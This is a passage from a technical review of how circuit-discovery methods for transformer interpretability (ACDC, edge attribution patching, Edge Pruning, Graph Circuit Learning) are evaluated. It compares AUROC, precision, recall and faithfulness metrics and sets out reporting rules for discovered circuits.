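Each time ACDC tests an edge by patching in the value from a corrupted prompt, it measures how far the output of the remaining graph H has moved from that of the full model G. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D, which is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they differ. ACDC deletes the edge permanently if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ,

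where τ is a threshold chosen by the researcher. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Because each test runs on whatever graph the earlier deletions have left, the order of the tests can change the result, and Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it did.

Each value of τ gives one graph, and so one point on the ROC curve. The 2023 evaluation compared ACDC with two older methods that select components instead of edges. Subnetwork Probing trains a mask over the components, and HISP ranks them by a gradient-based estimate of importance. For both methods, an edge counts as discovered if it joins two retained components.

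The references were five circuits from earlier work, two compiled with Tracr and three traced by hand. The published circuit for indirect object identification describes groups of attention heads and the connections between groups. Conmy and colleagues converted it into 1,041 edges by connecting every head in one group to every head in the next and adding the links to and from the MLPs. They count 32,923 candidate edges in GPT-2 Small, 432 more than the formula for the graph gives. The difference is exactly three per attention head, which suggests that their count includes the links from each head's query, key and value to its output.

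| Hand-traced circuit | Candidate edges | Reference edges | Accuracy of empty circuit | AUROC of ACDC | False edges ahead of an average true edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 32,923 | 1,041 | 96.8% | 0.869 | about 4,200 |
| Greater-Than | 32,923 | 262 | 99.2% | 0.853 | about 4,800 |
| Docstring | 1,377 | 37 | 97.3% | 0.982 | about 24 |

The last column multiplies one minus the AUROC by the number of absent edges. It is only a rough guide, because ACDC returns a series of graphs rather than a full ranking. Even so, it shows that an AUROC of 0.87 guarantees little on a graph of this size. In a ranking with that score, the number of absent edges ranked above the average edge of the indirect object identification circuit would be four times the number of edges in the circuit.

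These values also depend on how the curve is drawn. Conmy and colleagues joined the measured points with the most pessimistic path, which stays level between two points and rises only at the end. For a single graph, the area under this path is the true-positive rate times one minus the false-positive rate. The broad graph of the worked example (15 of 40 edges correct) would score 0.73, compared with 0.86 if straight lines joined the points. A random half of all edges would score about 0.25 instead of 0.5. An AUROC below 0.5 in this evaluation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a method did worse than guessing, and the values can't be compared with those from evaluations that draw straight lines.

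Changing ACDC's settings often affected AUROC more than changing the method. When ACDC minimised the loss of task performance instead of the KL divergence, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on indirect object identification and from 0.853 to 0.461 on Greater-Than. On the two Tracr circuits, it scored 0.679 and 0.200 when it replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, and 1.000 on both when it replaced them with zeros.

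### A precise circuit with a poor AUROC

In its best-known result, on Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them among the 262 in the reference circuit. Scored as a single graph, this result has a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.26 and an F1 of 0.41. Choosing 68 edges at random would have found about half a correct edge on average. This success is barely visible in the accuracy, which is 99.4% for the discovered circuit and 99.2% for an empty one.

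Conmy and colleagues obtained this circuit using the task metric as the objective. In that setting, ACDC's AUROC on Greater-Than was only 0.461. AUROC covers the whole range of circuit sizes, and most of that range consists of circuits far larger than anyone would want to interpret. Runs that kept more than 10% of the model's edges sometimes took hours, and Conmy and colleagues did not expect them to be very important for circuit discovery. Yet those runs supplied most of the points on the best part of their curves. In GPT-2 Small, 10% of the edges is about 3,300, more than three times the size of the largest reference circuit.

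### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for each edge it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), gives each edge the score

|(corrupted value − normal value) · gradient of the task metric with respect to the edge's value|.

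This score is a linear estimate of how much the metric would change if the corrupted value replaced the normal one. EAP averages the score over many pairs of prompts and keeps the k highest-scoring edges. KL divergence cannot be the metric because it is at its minimum when the model runs normally, so its gradient there is zero.

Syed and colleagues drew ROC curves for the three hand-traced circuits. EAP had the highest AUROC on two of them, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the highest on the third. EAP's performance was surprising because it only approximates the effects that ACDC measures, and on the docstring task its estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the measured effects. A good AUROC requires only that circuit edges usually score higher than other edges, so it does not show that the scores measure effects accurately.

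An ROC curve also shows little about the top of the ranking. On indirect object identification, only six edges outside the reference circuit had an estimated effect larger than 0.25 in either direction. A researcher who kept only edges above that threshold would have had at most six false edges. Six false edges give a false-positive rate of 0.0002, which is too small to see on the ROC curve.

Syed and colleagues also ran EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which gave better results on the docstring task than EAP alone. They scored this combination partly with Youden's J, the highest balanced score at any threshold. With 37 true edges and 1,340 absent ones, about 36 false edges lower this score as much as one missed edge.

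### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning, a method from Bhaskar and colleagues, gives every edge an adjustable weight between 0 (the corrupted value) and 1 (the normal value). It trains all the weights together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most of the weights to 0, then rounds each weight to 0 or 1. The main score, the KL divergence from the full model at a given circuit size, needs no reference circuit.

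The paper relies less on comparison with known edges. Edge Pruning recovered two Tracr circuits exactly, so every agreement score would be perfect for them. For the hand-traced circuits, Bhaskar and colleagues compared components, because the original studies had identified components but not the edges between them. A component counted as found if at least one retained edge touched it. Edge Pruning and ACDC performed similarly on this measure, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.81 respectively for indirect object identification, and 0.92 and 0.96 for Greater-Than. Their circuits differed much more in behaviour. With 96.6% of the edges removed and 200 prompts used for the search, the KL divergence on indirect object identification was 0.25 for Edge Pruning and 0.92 for ACDC.

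Scoring components instead of edges also makes the reference much denser. The indirect object identification circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads, or 18%, so selecting no heads would be 82% accurate, compared with 96.8% for selecting no edges.

The same paper compares two discovered circuits by the edges they share, a measure that true negatives cannot inflate. In CodeLlama-13B, a circuit for prompts with only an instruction had 1,041 edges (by coincidence, as many as the reference circuit for indirect object identification), and a circuit for prompts with worked examples had 1,464. They shared 653 edges, or 62.7% of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 0.4 edges on average.

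### InterpBench and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Hand-traced circuits contain errors, so Gupta and colleagues evaluated methods on InterpBench, where the circuit is known because the training enforced it. They ran five methods on 16 of the 86 small transformers and compared the AUROC over edges:

- ACDC scored significantly higher than Subnetwork Probing over components (p ≈ 0.0004). In about 74% of all pairings of an ACDC score with a Subnetwork Probing score, ACDC's was higher. The 2023 evaluation, with only five circuits, had not separated the two so clearly.
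- ACDC also did significantly better than a version of Subnetwork Probing that masks edges.
- The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and normal inputs, was not significant.
- Ordinary EAP did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suspect that very small gradients in these models were to blame.

Sixteen known circuits are a better basis for comparing methods than a few hand-traced ones, but all these results rest on AUROC. They show which method more reliably separates circuit edges from other edges over the whole range of circuit sizes. They don't show whether most of the edges in a circuit of the right size would be correct.

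The collection is also less varied than its size suggests. When Tan and colleagues prepared InterpBench for a later study, they found that 48 of the models had the same circuit as one of eight others, once each head's query, key and value connections were merged. An average over all the models would therefore count a few circuits many times.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), published in 2025, compares circuits at fixed sizes. According to Tan and colleagues, each method produces ten circuits, limited to 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and reports two numbers. The circuit performance ratio is the area under that curve, and the circuit–model distance is the area between the curve and the full model's level. Neither uses a reference circuit. When the true circuit is known, the same ten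 circuits give ten points on an ROC curve, and the AUROC is the area under the straight lines that join them.

Fixing the sizes in advance prevents researchers from choosing the size at which their own method looks best. But an AUROC computed from ten points depends heavily on where those points lie, as the next study shows.

### Tan and colleagues' study

Tan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what AUROC can hide, because they also report precision and recall for the same circuits. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning, trains a graph neural network on models with known circuits, then uses it to score the edges of models it has not seen. Before the network makes a prediction, neighbouring parts of the graph exchange information, a step called message passing. Tan and colleagues trained the network on 25 models and tested it on 16 others, 15 from InterpBench and one they built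 in the same way. No test model had the same program or circuit as a training model.

The test models are small, with graphs of 110 to 1,520 edges (median 262), and the median reference circuit contains 5.7% of the edges. Graph Circuit Learning had a median AUROC of 0.946 when evaluated at MIB's ten circuit sizes. Tan and colleagues then capped each discovered circuit at the number of edges in its reference circuit. Median precision was 0.534 and median recall was 0.462, so in a typical case nearly half of the proposed edges were wrong and more than half of the true edges were missing.

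To test whether message passing helps, they trained a version without it. The median AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926. At the size of the reference circuit, precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300. Mean average precision fell from 0.489 to 0.379. Without message passing, the model recovered about a third less of the typical circuit, a much larger loss than the drop in AUROC suggests.

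Results at the individual sizes show where the difference lies:

| Edges kept | Precision with message passing | Precision without | Recall with message passing | Recall without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.290 | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.027 |
| 2% | 0.472 | 0.270 | 0.390 | 0.189 |
| 5% | 0.374 | 0.339 | 0.688 | 0.525 |
| 10% | 0.301 | 0.276 | 0.892 | 0.868 |
| 20% | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.975 | 0.950 |
| 50% | 0.091 | 0.101 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

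The gap is large for circuits with 1% or 2% of the edges and almost gone by 20%, but most of the ROC curve's horizontal axis covers circuits larger than that. If a reference circuit has 5.7% of the edges and a method finds all of it within the top 20%, the false-positive rate at that point is 15%. The other 85% of the axis covers circuits with more than 20% of the model's edges. Merging the query, key and value connections makes the circuits somewhat larger and reduces this share, but it is still most of the axis. Both versions have found nearly all of the reference circuit by the 20% point, so their curves have the same area under them over most of the axis.

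At the three smallest sizes, 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, median precision and recall were zero for every method that selects edges. These zeros are little evidence about the methods, because such sizes can allow less than one edge. In a graph of 262 edges, 0.1% is a quarter of an edge and 0.2% is half an edge, so the circuit is empty, and Tan and colleagues give an empty circuit a precision of 0. In a graph of 110 edges, even 0.5% is only half an edge. Subnetwork Probing over components was the exception, with a precision of 0.412, because its sizes refer to the share of components kept.

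### How the methods compare

The study ran seven methods, counting the version without message passing as a separate method. One of them, PGExplainer, was developed to explain graph neural networks, and Tan and colleagues adapted it to circuits. In this table, precision and recall are medians at or below the reference size, and average precision is a mean over the 16 models. The last column gives the median AUROC from a second evaluation, which used every available threshold instead of ten sizes.

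| Method | Average precision | Precision | Recall | AUROC, all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.979 |
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.975 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.960 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.945 |
| The same without message passing | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.858 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.887 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.855 |
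| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.848 |

When AUROC was computed from ten sizes, EAP-IG had the highest median, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and Graph Circuit Learning at 0.946. When it was computed from all thresholds, ACDC ranked first and PGExplainer dropped to 0.887. The top three methods in this second ranking (ACDC, EAP-IG and EAP) also had the three highest precision and recall scores at the reference size. So in this study, only the AUROC from full curves ranked the three methods that recovered the most of the circuit at the top.

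The two versions also differ in other ways. With ten sizes, each method could build its circuits by taking the top edges or by a greedy search, whichever had worked better on validation data. With all thresholds, the selection procedure chose a different configuration of Graph Circuit Learning, and removing message passing from that configuration lowered the AUROC from 0.945 to 0.858. ACDC and Subnetwork Probing contributed at most 16 measured points each, whereas the other methods had one for every distinct score. Tan and colleagues treat the ten-size version as their main result because it tests every method at the same sizes.

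Average precision doesn't establish which method is best either. Graph Circuit Learning and EAP have nearly equal average precision, although EAP has higher precision and recall at the reference size. PGExplainer has higher average precision than both but lower precision. With 16 test models, some of these differences may be due to chance. The medians for Graph Circuit Learning also varied between training runs. The standard deviation for its AUROC was 0.014, not much less than the 0.020 drop from removing message passing.

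### Two kinds of inflation

An invented example with the study's typical proportions shows how AUROC and plain accuracy differ. The graph has 262 candidate edges, 15 of them true. One ranking puts eight true edges at the top and about 29 false edges ahead of each of the other seven. A weaker ranking puts five true edges at the top and about 27 false edges ahead of each of the other ten. Accuracy, precision and recall below are for a circuit made of a ranking's first 15 edges, except in the row for the empty circuit.

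| Answer | Accuracy | AUROC | Average precision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight true edges at the top | 94.7% | 0.946 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Five true edges at the top | 92.4% | 0.926 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Random ranking (expected) | 89.2% | 0.500 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Empty circuit | 94.3% | – | – | undefined | 0 |

Accuracy misranks poor circuits, again scoring the empty circuit above one that contains a third of the true edges. The papers on ACDC, EAP, Edge Pruning, InterpBench and Graph Circuit Learning all avoid this mistake. Where they report "accuracy", the term refers to how often a model or circuit gives the right output, not how many edges two graphs agree on.

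AUROC is weak near the top of its scale, where large differences in the usefulness of a circuit appear as very small differences in score. When AUROC falls from 0.946 to 0.926, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 5.4% to 7.4%, an increase of more than a third. A reader comparing the two scores is unlikely to notice this.

A high AUROC does indicate that a method has found real structure. In Tan and colleagues' typical case, Graph Circuit Learning's precision is 0.534, about nine times the 0.057 expected from a random selection of edges. But a high AUROC can't establish that a circuit small enough to read is mostly correct, as Tan and colleagues show directly for small trained transformers with one task each. This limitation should be more severe in larger models with sparser circuits. At GPT-2 Small's size, with the same AUROC of 0.946 against the circuit for indirect object identification,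 about 1,700 false edges would rank above the average true one.

### Reporting rules for circuits

The most useful reporting rule these evaluations suggest is to print four counts for every circuit: candidate edges, reference edges, discovered edges and correct edges. For ACDC's Greater-Than circuit, these are 32,923, 262, 68 and 68. A reader can use these counts to calculate accuracy, F1, kappa, the Matthews coefficient and the expected result of random guessing, whichever score the paper reports.

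Reports should give the number of candidate edges and define them by stating whether each head's query, key and value connections are separate or merged, whether links inside a head are included, and which edges the evaluator removed. Tan and colleagues count circuit sizes before merging and calculate precision after it, and they state this, so readers can follow the change.

For a method that ranks edges, precision and recall at the size of the reference circuit give most readers the information they want. If the true size would be unknown in practice, the evaluator should also report both at a few sizes fixed in advance, each large enough to include several edges. On a graph of 262 edges, that rules out sizes below about 1%. Average precision is a reasonable single number to report with AUROC, provided the evaluator also reports the density of the reference circuit.

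A paper that reports an area under a curve should also give the number of measured points and the rule for joining them. Any average should appear with the results for individual tasks, an explanation of how empty circuits were treated, and the number of distinct reference circuits.

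## When the reference circuit is uncertain, and tests of behaviour instead

Every agreement score covered so far treats the reference graph as correct. A method therefore gets a false positive when it finds an edge that the model uses but the reference lacks, and a false negative when it leaves out an edge that the reference includes but the model doesn't need. Conmy and colleagues warn that both errors probably occurred when they evaluated ACDC, because the people who had traced the language-model circuits by hand often reported limits to their understanding.

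### How reference errors change the scores

Suppose 5 of the 25 edges counted as false in the broad graph really belong to the circuit. The corrected reference then has 25 edges, and the broad graph contains 20 of them. The last two rows show the opposite error, in which 5 of the original 20 reference edges are unnecessary.

| Reference graph | TP | FP | FN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
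| Original, 20 edges | 15 | 25 | 5 | 96.2% | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Five missing edges added | 20 | 20 | 5 | 96.8% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Five surplus edges removed, none in the broad graph | 15 | 25 | 0 | 96.8% | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Five surplus edges removed, all in the broad graph | 10 | 30 | 5 | 95.5% | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

Adding the five missing edges to the reference raises the broad graph's F1 from 0.50 to 0.62 but its accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Correcting five edges can change accuracy by at most 5/780. The empty graph's accuracy drops from 97.4% to 96.8%, so it ties with the broad graph. The broad graph's lead in F1 over the cautious graph, which has 6 of its 8 edges correct, also grows. If neither of the cautious graph's two false edges is among the five added, its F1 falls from 0.43 to 0.36.

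In the last row, the original reference made the method look better than it was. An evaluator who doubts particular edges can compute the scores with and without them and report the range.

Even in a compiled model, the correct reference can depend on the test. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined the two Tracr models from the ACDC evaluation. One of them reads a sequence of characters and outputs, at each position, the proportion so far that are "x". Its reference circuit includes an edge from the input to an attention head, from which the model uses only each token's position. Replacing the edge's value with zeros destroys that information, but replacing it with the value from another prompt preserves it, because the positions are the same in every prompt. The edge therefore belongs in the circuit under the first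 test but not under the second.

Conmy and colleagues chose reference edges that the models need under the first procedure, but used the second in their main runs. Miller and colleagues matched the references to the second procedure and adapted the two component-based methods to test edges. All three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC's low AUROCs on these models came from the mismatch between references and procedure, not from a failure to find the circuits. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct reference circuits for real-world transformers.

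### Several circuits for one behaviour

A discovered circuit can also differ from a correct reference and still work. Niels and Iván, in a post about circuit evaluation, give the example of a task with two steps. Component A does the first, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the second. Normally B₁ suppresses B₂, but if a researcher disables B₁, B₂ takes over. The circuits {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} both perform the task perfectly but share only A. If one were the reference and a method returned the other, half of the returned circuit's components would count as false positives. Real transformers contain similar backups, including heads in GPT-2 Small for indirect object identification.

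Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted every alternative in very small networks. They trained one network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then ran every possible subcircuit without the rest of the network, and 85 had perfect accuracy. They also found, on average, 536 consistent ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR.

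As the width of the hidden layers increased from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of circuits. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts overstate the variety, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. Choosing the smallest circuit would remove many such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation.

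*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar pattern in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Repeated runs selected different edges, but across the five models, circuits were on average 99% to 102% as accurate on another run's test data as on their own. To check that the tests could detect a real difference, the researchers also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in both edges and behaviour.

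### How well overlap predicts behaviour

Low overlap with a reference can mean that the discovered circuit is wrong or that it uses another working route. A researcher can measure the circuit's faithfulness to tell these apart.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, compared overlap with faithfulness across nine tasks in GPT-2 Small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They then measured the overlap between each pair of circuits as intersection over union, and ran each circuit on the other's task.

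Overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. But extreme cases are easy to predict, since circuits with almost nothing in common should fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones should succeed. Hanna and colleagues found that moderate overlap had little predictive value. For example, the circuit for naming a capital city's country and the circuit for naming a thing's category, such as "gems" for diamonds, had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.20 on the category task. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both results.

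The effect of overlap also depends on which edges the circuits share. The edge from the input to the first MLP is often essential. On subject–verb agreement, ordinary EAP found no faithful circuit with fewer than 1,000 edges, partly because many of the heads it selected received no input from the rest of the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed disconnected parts from its 100-edge and 200-edge circuits, no edges remained. The other methods avoided this failure by scoring the edge into the first MLP highly. In an agreement score, missing that edge counts as one false negative, the same as missing an edge with hardly any effect.

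### Normalised faithfulness and its two areas

Performance measures have different ranges on different tasks, so researchers rescale them. *MIB* defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)]/[m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is performance on the task, M is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, meaning the model with every component disabled. The benchmark measures performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the answer that would fit the corrupted prompt. If this difference is 3.5 for the full model, −0.5 for the empty circuit and 2.7 for the discovered circuit, then faithfulness is 3.2/4 = 0.8.

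The empty circuit always has a faithfulness score of 0 and the full model always has a score of 1. A method can no longer do well by returning nothing, but it can get a perfect score by returning everything, as it can under structural intervention distance, so faithfulness needs to be reported with the circuit's size. Scores can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

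The two areas that *MIB* reports, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit–model distance (CMD), take size into account. If C_k is the circuit that a method returns when it may keep a share k of the edges, they are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. A higher CPR is better, while the best CMD is 0. If a circuit has a faithfulness of 1.3, the extra 0.3 improves CPR but worsens CMD, because the circuit no longer behaves like the model. CPR is more useful for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including components that reduce performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) and *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) report results on both.

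*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticises how CMD treats harmful components. A method that correctly identifies a strong negative component will include it in the circuit, which can lower faithfulness and so raise CMD, where a higher score is worse.

A method that always returned the empty circuit would have a CPR of 0 and a CMD of 1. Random circuits in *MIB* had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. These values look better than the empty circuit's mainly because the benchmark joins its measured points with straight lines, and the last two points are at 50% and 100% of the edges. If a method's circuits recover nothing at any size up to 50%, the line from there to the full model still adds a triangle with an area of 0.25, so a method that found nothing useful can have a CMD of 0.75.

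The areas also give little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recover nothing at sizes up to 5% of the edges and match the full model from 10% upwards would have a CMD of only about 0.07. That would look respectable, since the best method overall in *MIB*, a version of EAP-IG, had CMDs from 0.00 to 0.22 depending on the model and task. Yet in GPT-2 Small, 5% of the edges is about 1,600, more than the entire reference circuit for indirect object identification. Reporting faithfulness at each size would reveal the failure.

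A method can do well on behaviour and badly on edge agreement. Exact edge patching, which measures each edge's effect instead of estimating it, had the lowest CMD in *MIB* for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, 0.02. On another model, trained to contain a known circuit for the same task, its AUROC was 0.28, below the 0.44 for random scores. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models differ and the researchers ran the slow exact method on fewer examples.

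### How researchers disable the rest of the model

To measure faithfulness, a researcher must replace the normal values outside the circuit. Miller and colleagues list six choices in designing such a test. For example, the researcher can disable whole components or single edges, at every position in the prompt or only at some. The replacement values can be zeros, averages over many prompts, or values from one corrupted prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made all the same choices.

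These choices change the results considerably. The original study of indirect object identification reported that its circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. It specified the circuit by its edges but tested it by replacing whole components with averages at selected positions. When Miller and colleagues replaced the edges outside the circuit instead, the median recovery was well over 100%. The score generally fell when they used values from corrupted prompts instead of averages, and also when they replaced values at every position.

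The recovery percentage also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 50% and 200%, gives 125%. On the real circuit, averaging percentages also gave a substantially higher figure, and recovery on a few prompts was tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can match the model on average and still differ from it on many individual prompts, so Miller and colleagues encourage researchers to evaluate the worst case as well.

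They argue that the replacement values partly define the task. Zeros remove everything a component contributes, so a circuit tested with zeros must include the mechanism that decides the next word should be a name. Averages over similar prompts preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose the right one. A circuit can therefore pass one test and fail the other without either test being wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits in all but the smallest model kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy when the researchers used values from corrupted prompts. With averages, the circuits' accuracy was between 14% and 68%, and with zeros it fell to near chance in the largest models. The values from corrupted prompts had an advantage because the researchers had also used them to find the circuits.

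### Keeping edges or whole components

An edge-level test keeps normal values only on the edges the method selected. A source-level test keeps them on every edge leaving a component that has at least one selected edge, so unselected edges can also carry information.

In the worked example, suppose the cautious graph's eight edges start from components 1, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35. A source-level test would keep every edge from those components, which is 179 edges, or 23% of the model, instead of 8. It would give the same score to any other graph whose edges start from the same eight components, even if the two graphs shared no edges. A source-level test can therefore show that a method found useful components, but not that it found the right connections between them.

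*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared source-level and edge-level accuracy for the core edges, which appeared in the circuits for all five word-frequency conditions. Across the five models, the core's accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 at source level but only 0.12 to 0.62 at edge level. The gap was 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, where the core looks almost sufficient at source level but recovers only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy at edge level.

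*MIB* partly corrects for this by counting each selected component as all of its outgoing edges when calculating circuit size. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, selecting components by a gradient-based estimate gave a CMD of 0.38, compared with 0.03 for selecting edges by the same kind of estimate. Component circuits do poorly under this rule because each component uses so much of the edge budget. Reports of source-level results should include the number of edges active in the test as well as the number the method selected.

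### What each kind of test can catch

Agreement scores and faithfulness respond differently to the same problem:

| Problem | Agreement with a reference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Essential edge missing | One false negative | Can fall sharply |
| Harmless extra edges | False positives | Little or no change |
| A different circuit that also works | Errors | No penalty |
| Mistakes in the reference | Distorted score | No effect |
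| Backup component missing | False negatives if the reference includes its edges | No change |

A completeness test can catch the missing backup in the last row. The researcher disables the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, then checks whether the two still perform alike. In Niels and Iván's example, disabling B₁ breaks the circuit {A, B₁} but not the full model, which still has B₂. Hanna and colleagues expect circuits that are both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. However, testing every combination of parts takes a lot of computation, and it isn't obvious how to choose a sensible sample of combinations.

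Even a test designed to detect unnecessary components can miss them. A common minimality test checks whether removing each component ever changes performance much. Niels and Iván describe a circuit in which one component always adds 1 to the output and another always subtracts 1. Removing either one makes the output wrong, so both pass as necessary, even though removing both together changes nothing.

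As a control, Conmy and colleagues also ran their methods on networks with reset weights. All the methods matched the trained network's behaviour much better than the reset network's. But Subnetwork Probing and HISP made some progress on the reset network, especially with values replaced by zeros, and Conmy and colleagues consider these two methods somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.
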